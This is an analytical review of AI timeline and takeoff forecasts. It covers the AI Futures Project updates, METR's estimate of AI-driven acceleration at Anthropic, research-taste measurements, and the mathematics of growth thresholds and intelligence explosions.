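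Kokotajlo found that a shorter doubling time removed most of the delay caused by assuming exponential growth. With horizons doubling about every four months, as they had since companies began training models heavily by reinforcement learning, the exponential curve reached the horizon required for the Automated Coder in 2030. He was not sure the recent rate would last, since companies could not keep scaling up that training so quickly. He also doubted that it made sense to change the curve without changing the required horizon, because someone who expects steady doublings interprets a long horizon differently.

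By April 2026 the forecast dates were earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. He cut the required task horizon from three years to one, and the update cut the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. If the doubling time stays constant, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about seven months. METR's measurements provided some evidence about the doubling time, but not about whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year or three.

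### Replacing horizons with coding speed-up

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, rather than to task horizons. They also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. They listed two "huge weaknesses" of the horizon method: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether a finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is.

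Their simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for the amount above 1, and a speed-up of 20x for an Automated Coder. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log2(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, the speed-up would reach 20x in spring 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to an Automated Coder |
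|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last | 18 |
| Target of 32x instead of 20x | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Present speed-up of 4x instead of 2x | 13 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04x instead of 2x | 44 |

An α of 0.1, which had brought Lifland's ten-year horizon forward by three years, now changes the date by three months, mainly because only about four doublings remain instead of sixteen, so faster-than-exponential growth has less effect. The target is also finite by construction, which removes the threshold at α = 0. In the full model, the speed-up grows faster than exponentially near the end, as AI takes over the last coding tasks, but the authors consider this far less important than it was for horizons.

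The uncertainty is now about the present speed-up, which is very hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04x comes from a METR study that found speed-ups between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4x. The table gives 44 months for a speed-up of 1.04x and 13 months for 4x.

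The doubling time comes from similar surveys. Anthropic staff had reported 1.25x seven months before they reported 4x, so the excess over 1x doubled about every two months. The authors raised this to 3.5 months to correct for an unusually strong model at the end of the period. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. If staff always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, only the starting level is wrong, but if they exaggerate more as their enthusiasm grows, the doubling time is wrong too.

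Kokotajlo took some comfort from getting nearly the same date from horizons, speed-up and revenue. These estimates deserve less weight than three independent measurements would, because he guessed the key inputs to each and already had a view about the answer. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, although they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs.

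A better measurement would assign people to different AI systems at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. With Claude Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8x. Kokotajlo's method needs a comparison with no AI, so the result depends on how much Opus 4.6 itself sped people up. If it made them 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast, and the excess over 1x more than tripled. If Opus 4.6 gave 3x, the excess rose by a factor of 2.2. The pilot also covered only one task, on which progress is easy to check, but a series of such experiments could replace the surveys. Kokotajlo asked for something like this in December 2025.

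### The November 2026 forecasts

Three months after the August update, the authors moved their dates much earlier. The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

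Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

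In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November 2026. All of the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, and in August Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

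| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |
| Research taste, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own speed-up, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

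The forecast now gives an early date even without an accelerating curve. Its simplest extrapolation of research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results, is a straight line that assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date in 2027. If Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9, and everything else were unchanged, the straight line would give a date between October 2027 and the end of that year or shortly after. The full effect of the lower figure is probably larger, because the authors also used METR's estimate to decide which values of the other inputs were plausible.

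In METR's own November tests, however, AI was weakest at judgement about research. In August, Halstead had cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but the tasks had checkable answers. If that skill doesn't carry over to designing a useful evaluation, the trend line for task horizons starts from the wrong place, and its growth rate makes little difference.

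The February 2027 date is much less secure. The authors got it by discarding every run of their model that failed to match the 1.7x estimate, which even for Kokotajlo was more than 96 percent of them. The remaining runs have unusually strong feedback from AI to research, because little else in the model could produce that much acceleration. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, or if 1.7x is too high, the filter keeps the wrong runs. The authors acknowledge that their model failed here and say they could reach no strong conclusion about why. When they also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2x in May, the dates moved later.

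METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread, pointed out after METR's report that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same boost a year later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

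A one-off boost would undermine the February date, but not necessarily the later 2027 ones. If Anthropic moved to a faster pace and stays there, the straight-line forecast still holds. It fails if the gains from reasoning training run out, as Kokotajlo had expected. If AI is causing the acceleration and each improvement speeds up the next, the straight-line forecast is too slow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this. The route to the Automated Coder no longer includes a threshold, but what happens afterwards still depends on one, namely whether AI's contribution to research compounds.

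## After AI research is automated, does progress speed up or slow down?

In the AI Futures Model, whether progress speeds up once AI does all the research at a leading company depends mainly on how fast AI's research taste improves compared with how fast ideas get harder to find. In December 2025, the forecasters' median estimate was on the side of the threshold where progress slows down. By August 2026, their estimates fell on both sides of it.

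### Acceleration from taste alone

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines a company's research effort as its experiment throughput multiplied by its research taste. Throughput depends on the company's chips and coding labour, and taste determines how much it learns from each experiment. Research effort makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute, and AI trained with more effective compute has better taste.

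Better coding eventually stops helping much. The model combines coding labour and experiment computing power with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, and because this is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps throughput. The fastest takeoffs therefore usually need a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in research taste make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last, even with coding and chips held fixed.

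The condition for this follows from the research equation. Let S be software efficiency, and suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. If chips are fixed, only software can raise effective compute, so taste grows as S^m. With throughput also fixed,

dS/dt = kS^(1 + m − β)

This is the same growth law with p = 1 + m − β, where the taste parameter m replaces λ. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β.

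The forecasters express the result as b, the length of each doubling of research speed relative to the one before. With throughput fixed, research speed doubles whenever taste does. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the last, and it takes 1/m of them to double taste, so

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Doublings get shorter if b is below 1 and longer if it is above 1. In this model, b can't fall below 0.5, no matter how fast taste improves.

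The December medians were m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, which give b = 1.2. This is closer to the threshold of 1 than it seems. Each doubling of taste takes 20 percent longer than the last, but it consists of about four doublings of software efficiency, each taking only 5 percent longer than the one before. If taste improved 27 percent faster for the same growth in effective compute, b would be 1.

### Why a b above 1 can still mean a fast takeoff

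The *AI 2027* takeoff model had a b of 0.66, which its authors round to 0.7. They derived this value by working backwards from a guess about how long human researchers alone would take to get from a superhuman coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the December model, b was below 1 in 38 percent of simulations and below 0.7 in 17 percent. The authors attribute most of the change between the two models to a lower estimate of how quickly AI gains taste.

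Only 17 percent of simulations had a b as low as *AI 2027*'s, but 38 percent went from a superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as *AI 2027*'s median forecast. One reason is that the December model lets the stock of chips grow, whereas the *AI 2027* model did not.

Going from the top human's taste to that of a superintelligent AI researcher also takes fewer than four doublings. In the model, top researchers have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The model defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the top human is twice the top human's lead over the median, which on its scale means about 14 times the top human's taste. If the first doubling takes six months, all of them together take about 15 months at b = 0.7, 23 at b = 1 and 30 at b = 1.2, even with no new chips.

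When b is only slightly above 1, new chips also have a large effect, because they allow more experiments and bigger training runs, which raise taste. With the December medians and abundant coding labour, software efficiency would eventually grow about 13 times as fast as the stock of chips. Progress would take a long time to settle at that rate, and taste would probably reach its limits first, but progress need not fade if a company keeps buying chips.

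With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 percent within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Early automation also tended to go with a fast takeoff. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent had a b below the *AI 2027* value. This correlation came partly from the forecasters' assumption that when coding improves quickly, research taste does too. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was right, since a later takeoff would start with far more chips.

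### Three inputs, mostly guesses

The estimate of b depends on the gap in taste between top and median researchers, the speed at which AI moves up that scale, and β.

The first input, the 3.7-fold gap, is a judgement about the top 0.1 percent of researchers. The model then assumes that each further step up the scale multiplies taste by the same factor, even well beyond human ability. A survey of 12 people gave some support to this assumption within the human range, though one of the forecasters advised taking it with "a huge grain of salt". With the other December medians unchanged, b falls below 1 if the gap exceeds about 5.3-fold.

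*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online exchange, suggests a much bigger gap. It opens with the guess that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, despite having nearly the same brains, genes and experience. If such small differences matter so much, human taste is probably far from a limit. Even a tenfold gap between the top and the median would put b at about 0.82. But some of the apparent gap may come from luck or better resources. And even if taste can improve a lot, b depends on how much effective compute each improvement takes, which we can't infer from the room for improvement.

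In December, the forecasters had no direct measurements of the second input, which is how fast AI moves up the scale. They looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures and assumed that taste would behave similarly.

They call their estimate of β, the third input, "fairly aggressive". In their model, doubling both coding labour and experiment computing power multiplies throughput by 2^0.5 to 2^0.65. With β at 0.315, software efficiency then doubles 1.6 to 2.1 times, so r is between 1.6 and 2.1, higher than the estimates from chess and company data. If β were 0.4, b would be about 1.5.

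### The August 2026 revisions

In August 2026, the forecasters started simulating the leading company's training runs, because a better algorithm doesn't improve an AI's taste until someone trains a model with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecast. Halstead also gave a 25 percent chance to delays that the forecasting model omits, and in those cases he set a minimum takeoff time of six months.

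Early results from a new test of taste by the research organisation P-Zero Research pointed the other way. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI moves up the scale from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, and his estimate of the human gap from 3.7 to 4. If the other December medians still held, those changes would lower b from 1.2 to about 1.07. Halstead's figures, 2.69 and 4.35, would lower it to about 0.92. Lifland's colleague Kokotajlo looked at the same preliminary data and kept his estimate of the speed at 3, so their inputs fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

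### Measuring taste directly

P-Zero published the full results in October. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated taste from coding skill by limiting the AI under test to proposing experiments and interpreting the results. A second AI, the same one throughout, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. An AI that matches the baseline's final result in 20 hours instead of 40 scores 2x.

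The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3x (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that (interval 1.7 to 5 months). The quality of the final results doubled about every 15 months, with no significant change of pace. The newest systems reached expert-level results much sooner but did not go far beyond them.

The speed score is the more relevant one for the AI Futures Model, because doubling taste in the model doubles the speed of research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate into the model with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

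In Kokotajlo's inputs, taste doubled about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 51 percent of his simulations had b below 1, one doubling per 8 points must be close to the rate at which b equals 1. Treating it as exactly that rate gives a rough b for each measured rate.

| Rate of improvement in taste | Index points per doubling | Approximate b |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal before December 2025 | 15.7 | 1.9 |
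| TasteVal since then, slow end of the interval | 8.8 | 1.07 |
| Kokotajlo's August inputs | 8 | 1 |
| TasteVal since then, central estimate | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| TasteVal since then, fast end of the interval | 3.1 | 0.65 |

Most of the recent interval for b is below 1, which is the best evidence so far for acceleration. But it covers less than a year, and the earlier rate would put b far above 1. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also helped design the test, so the test isn't fully independent of the forecasts it now supports.

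Jaffe and Sherburn also tested their result in Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI runs the whole laboratory, progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range of inputs. But if a third of research spending still goes to people, progress can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending, as they probably do now.

### Does the measured trend carry over to real research?

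TasteVal's tasks are small and easy to score, which probably overstates AI's taste. But if they overstate every system's taste by the same factor, b is unaffected, because it depends only on how fast taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether the factor is the same by hiding the scoring rule on four tasks. Scores fell by roughly half for both systems. Opus 5.0 scored about 8 times as high as the older Opus 4.5 with the rule visible, and more than 9 times as high with it hidden. So messier tasks didn't obviously slow the trend, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

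The test also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a structural component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human ones. AI has improved more slowly at a related skill, predicting the results of experiments. Kokotajlo and others hope that very good taste would let researchers foresee results and skip experiments. When asked to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best systems closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that noise makes unavoidable. On the current trend, they would not close 90 percent of it until 2030.

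ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, models what happens if the hard-to-check part of taste lags behind. In this version, AI gets better at finding small experiments that still work at scale by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. It gets better at judging whether a measured gain has real value by only 0.5. AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both skills improve at the faster rate. The 0.5 is an assumption, but METR's finding that AI-designed evaluations were useless to its staff suggests that the lag is real.

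The November 2026 forecasts don't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI of this kind would arrive before 2028, largely because of the 1.7-fold acceleration they attributed to AI at Anthropic. That figure measures how much AI helps now, whereas b depends on whether the help grows faster than the problems get harder. Davidson's model, one of the simple models they cite, gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software-only singularity happens.

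Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computing power for experiments probably caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. In the AI Futures Model, that part would count as higher throughput and wouldn't be evidence about taste. Tadepalli also notes that METR studied only AI research. AI could become superhuman at AI research and still need data from other fields to surpass the experts in them, so even a b well below 1 wouldn't guarantee general superintelligence soon.

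Of the three inputs, only the speed at which taste improves has been measured directly. The same method could measure the human gap if dozens of researchers attempted each task instead of two or three. β is harder to measure, for the same reasons as r. If taste also doubled every 4.6 points on messy research, β would have to be about 74 percent above Kokotajlo's estimate to bring b back up to 1. Published estimates of r differ from one another by more than 74 percent.

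## Does crossing a growth threshold matter over a finite period?

The thresholds in growth models mostly concern long-run outcomes, such as whether software efficiency ever becomes infinite. Governments and companies usually need narrower answers, such as how long AI software will take to become a thousand times as efficient. Which side of the threshold a parameter falls on can matter a great deal for those answers, or hardly at all.

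### How long a thousandfold rise takes

In the growth law dA/dt = kA^p, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times from A = 1 to A = M gives

t = (M^(1 − p) − 1) / (k(1 − p))

When p is exactly 1, the sum is (ln M)/k instead. The table uses k = 1.

| Growth exponent p | Time to a thousand | Time to a million | Time to a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 | 1,998 | 2 million |
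| 0.9 | 10.0 | 29.8 | 148 |
| 1.0 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Raising p from 0.9 to 1.1 halves the time a thousandfold rise takes. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that time to a sixth, even though p stays below the threshold. Between 0.5 and 1.5 the time differs by a factor of 32, so a forecaster who can't narrow p to a smaller range has little idea when the thousandfold rise will come.

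With exponents of 1 − e and 1 + e, the times needed for an M-fold rise differ by a factor of exactly M^e. For a thousandfold rise and e = 0.1, the factor is about 2, so a twofold error in k, the initial pace, would matter just as much. With the same e, the factor is about 4 for a millionfold rise and about 16 for a trillionfold rise.

The threshold looks more important if we fix the period instead of the gain. At time 10, A is about a thousand at p = 0.9 and infinite at p = 1.1. The difference is so large because the second curve is so steep by then that even a short delay greatly changes A. The real difference depends on how far A can rise. If software could improve only a millionfold, the gap at time 10 would be at most a factor of a thousand.

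### Three years of progress in one

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates software progress after AI takes over all the research at a leading company. The simulation starts with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. It keeps the stock of chips fixed and draws four inputs at random for each run.

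| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, relative to 2020–24 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ, reduced to allow for fixed chips | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At least three years of AI progress fit into one year in 57 percent of runs, and at least ten years do in 18 percent. A year of progress here means AI's total gain from chips and software in a recent year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that gain to software, so achieving three years of progress in one year through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

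The middle values of r and λ give a growth exponent of only 1.05, so the threshold shouldn't matter much for modest gains. A simplified version of the model shows this, keeping r constant during each run, setting λ at 0.3, and using Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software had recently been doubling every three months. Three years of progress is then 24 doublings, and ten years is 80.

| r | Growth exponent p | Initial speed-up needed for three years of progress in one | For ten years in one |
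|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 45 | over 100,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 12 | 295 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 2.4 | 1.18 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

For three years of progress, the required initial speed-up falls smoothly as r rises, with no jump at r = 1. Even at r = 0.8, it is within the range Davidson and Houlden consider plausible. For ten years of progress, an r of 0.8 would require an initial speed-up of 295, far above their maximum of 32.

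The returns to research, r, affect the three-year result more than any other input. Moving r from the bottom to the top of the middle half of its range cuts the time for three years of progress from 32 months to just over 3 months, a factor of nine. Moving the initial speed-up across the middle half of its own range changes that time by a factor of four. The limits of software have little effect because even the nearest limit is six years of progress away.

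For ten years of progress, the limits matter about as much as r. The limits are less than ten years of progress away in 40 percent of runs, and r starts below 1 in 42 percent. So only about 35 percent of runs start with r above 1 and enough room for ten years of progress. The actual figure is lower, at 18 percent, because r falls during a run. Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from it each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero at the limit.

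If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. If the limit is 11 years' worth of progress away, progress stops accelerating after less than two years' worth. Even so, with all the inputs at their middle values, three years' worth of progress takes only about seven months. Most of the time saved comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

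A variant of the simulation fits this account. It starts before AI has taken over all the research and phases in the speed-up, with a middle r of 1.7 and limits three years further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59 percent, but the chance of ten years rises to 32 percent.

### How far software can improve

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimate of how far training efficiency can improve before reaching its limits is mostly guesswork. They suppose that a company uses 10^28 arithmetic operations to train the first AI that can take over its research. A human brain performs an estimated 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, so matching its efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. They widen this figure to a range from a hundredfold to a millionfold.

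Davidson and Houlden then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than in the brain. For example, people don't live long enough to learn from enough data (a factor of 10 to 100,000), and they spend much of their time on material irrelevant to AI research (a factor of 3 to 10). Multiplying seven such factors gives between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10^10 because it seemed extremely high and some gains may be counted twice. The total gain from the first such AI to the limit is then 10^6 to 10^16. The largest past efficiency gain they cite is about a hundredfold over three years, in the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2.

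Although these limits are uncertain, we can use them to judge how precisely we need to know p. Over a 10^16-fold improvement, the times at p = 0.99 and p = 1.01 differ by a factor of 1.4, so people planning for software progress don't need to know whether p is above or below 1 if it is that close.

The limits also affect forecasts that put r well above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that at an r of about 1.39, software progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. Reaching that pace requires 8.5 doublings of software efficiency, or about a 360-fold improvement.

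That calculation uses the implausibly high λ of 1.40. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration takes about 37 months and requires software to improve nearly 900,000-fold. That is close to the lowest limit in Davidson and Houlden's range, and in their model r would have fallen below 1 well before that point. So even if r starts above 1, software may approach its limit before progress becomes ten times as fast.

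### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines which growth laws reach infinity in finite time. Under a law dA/dt = f(A), the total time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) up to infinity. Growth is singular if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition.

The law dA/dt = A log A narrowly fails this condition. If u is the natural logarithm of A, then du/dt = u, so u grows exponentially. A therefore grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date.

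If the law is dA/dt = A(log A)^1.1 instead, then u = log A follows du/dt = u^1.1, and starting from u = 1, both u and A become infinite at time 10. The threshold exponent of 1 now applies to log A rather than to A. Crossing it matters even less for a finite gain. Although A becomes infinite in finite time only under A(log A)^1.1, a thousandfold rise takes 1.87 time units under that law and 2.07 under A log A.

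Ord suggests that A log A could describe AI research if each researcher learned a little from all the others, so that individual output rose with the logarithm of their number. He concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this narrow zone. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with a technological singularity, favoured the same law in 2003. He found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

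### The time each cycle takes

Ord's more important argument is that AI improves in discrete steps. A person or an AI has to design a better system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. The length of this cycle is the generation time. If it never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A stays finite no matter how fast the gains grow.

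If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting at A = 1, it becomes infinite at time 1. If growth instead happens in cycles that each take one unit of time and add A² to A, then A is only 2 at time 1. It reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million at times 2 through 5. This is still very fast growth, but a forecaster who ignored the length of each cycle would have expected all of it before time 1.

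Singular growth in Ord's model requires that the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to have a finite sum, and that the gains from all those cycles add up to infinity. Chalmers's generation times of two years, one year, six months and so on shrink fast enough. If the nth cycle takes 1/n, the times shrink towards zero too slowly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows without limit. If it takes 1/n^1.01, the total is finite, at about 101.

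To show how sharp this condition is, Ord compares two processes:

- In one, the nth cycle takes 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. It never reaches infinity.
- In the other, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. It does reach infinity.

Over any realistic period, however, classifying the two processes by whether they reach infinity in finite time ranks them in the wrong order. Starting from A = 1, four cycles take about 2.1 time units in either process. By then the process that never reaches infinity has reached a 620-digit number, while the singular one, which does reach infinity, is at about 3. The singular process catches up only in the last instant before time 101.

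Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and better pretraining, the main stage of training, takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if nothing else changes. In the 17-month calculation, for example, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes about two weeks, but training runs can last three months or more, according to the same paper.

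How much a minimum cycle length matters depends on how short it is. If each cycle doubles software efficiency, the first takes three months, and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, efficiency becomes infinite after 30 months unless there is a minimum.

| Shortest possible cycle | Cycles completed in 30 months | Improvement in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 1,024-fold |
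| 2 months | 13 | 8,192-fold |
| 1 month | 20 | about a millionfold |
| Half a month | 27 | about 134 million-fold |
| None | Infinitely many | Infinite |

All of these cases except the last grow exponentially in the long run. But the improvement with a minimum cycle length of half a month is over 100,000 times the improvement with a constant three-month cycle. Ord expects growth to follow something like this pattern, accelerating while cycles get shorter, then settling into a much faster exponential and finally levelling off near some limit.

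Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which the company trains each new AI from scratch. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training time has to halve, which uses some of the efficiency gains. The results hardly changed. But this version assumes that training time can keep falling for as long as progress accelerates, so it doesn't test what would happen if training runs reached a minimum length.

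Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes the related objection that the standard research equation lets technology advance arbitrarily quickly if there are enough researchers. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Some computations in experiments also have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results.

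In Trammell's model, an explosion requires r above 1, but that alone is no longer enough. The outcome also depends on how quickly people or AI find ways for more researchers to work in parallel. If these methods improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds and r above 1 produces an explosion. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower. If they improve more slowly than that, growth is still exponential, only at a faster rate. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how fast these methods improve.

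Over a finite period, how much research labour companies can already use may matter more than how fast that amount grows. Suppose they could use a thousand times today's research labour, but no more. If λ is 0.6, the research equation implies that software progress would at first be 63 times as fast. If β is 0.5, growth would slow to its original percentage rate only after efficiency had improved about 4,000-fold. Trammell expects a large one-time jump when AI researchers replace human ones, because the AI researchers can share code and experimental results without years of training.

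### What a finite record can show

Suppose that an AI's capability follows e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months since the start, an example Ord gives of growth that never becomes infinite. Its growth rate rises by 10 percentage points a month, reaching 10 percent a month at the end of the first month, 20 percent at the end of the second and 30 percent at the end of the third. This looks like the start of singular growth, and a power law fitted to the first and third months has an exponent of about 3.7 and predicts infinite capability five weeks after the third month. At that point, capability is actually only 2.4 times its value at the start.

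Ord concludes that no measurement over a finite range can confirm or rule out singular growth unless we assume a functional form. The integral in the blow-up condition runs to infinity, so faster growth in one range can make up for slow growth in another. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose estimating the exponent from records of power use, data and benchmark scores, and raising an alarm if it goes above 1. The estimate depends on the scale chosen for the scores, although they hold that it doesn't. If capability starts at 1 and grows exponentially, its exponent is 1. Adding 1 to every score raises the measured exponent to 2 at the start, even though the AI hasn't changed.

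Jafari and colleagues also show how limits on power, memory and bandwidth can rule out infinite capability in a finite time. This result is useful mathematically but is a weak guarantee of safety, because their condition, an exponent of at most 1 with a bounded multiplier, would still allow an AI to double its capability every day. They also discuss limits that keep capability below a stated level, which would offer much more protection.

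Ord defends classifying growth by its behaviour at infinity by noting that computer scientists find similar classes useful even though every real computer is finite. This analogy is better for understanding why growth accelerates than for predicting how much AI will improve by a given date.

### A test for thresholds that matter

Whether a growth threshold matters for a decision depends on the gain required and the deadline. If the gain takes n doublings, reaching it takes 2^(ne) times as long at an exponent of 1 − e as at 1 + e. This factor exceeds 2 only if n times e is above 1. For ten doublings, the exponents must therefore be more than 0.1 from the threshold of 1, and for fifty doublings, more than 0.02.

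The threshold matters for the decision if the deadline falls between the times at the two ends of the credible range. One should repeat the calculation with low and high values for the initial pace, and check that the limits of software and the generation time leave room for the gain. Suppose a government needs a year to put safeguards in place, and wants to know whether three years of AI progress will arrive sooner. The simplified version of Davidson and Houlden's model gives these times:

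| Initial speed-up | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 25 |
| 8 | 17 | 6 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

With an initial speed-up of 8, the safeguards are ready in time only if r is below 1. With a speed-up of 2, the government has enough time even if r is above 1, and with a speed-up of 32, it has too little even if r is below 1. Learning that r is 0.8 would therefore be reassuring only if we also knew that the initial speed-up was well below 12.

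The threshold matters much more for ten years of progress. With a speed-up of 8 and no limits in the way, that much progress takes 10 months if r stays at 1.2 and 37 years if r stays at 0.8. But Jones and Tonetti's threshold for economic growth doesn't matter for most decisions, because being just above it instead of just below would change little before 2075.

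## When does faster growth justify a risk of extinction?

Economists have modeled how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that could make everyone much richer. Their answers depend heavily on risk aversion γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

### Jones's gamble

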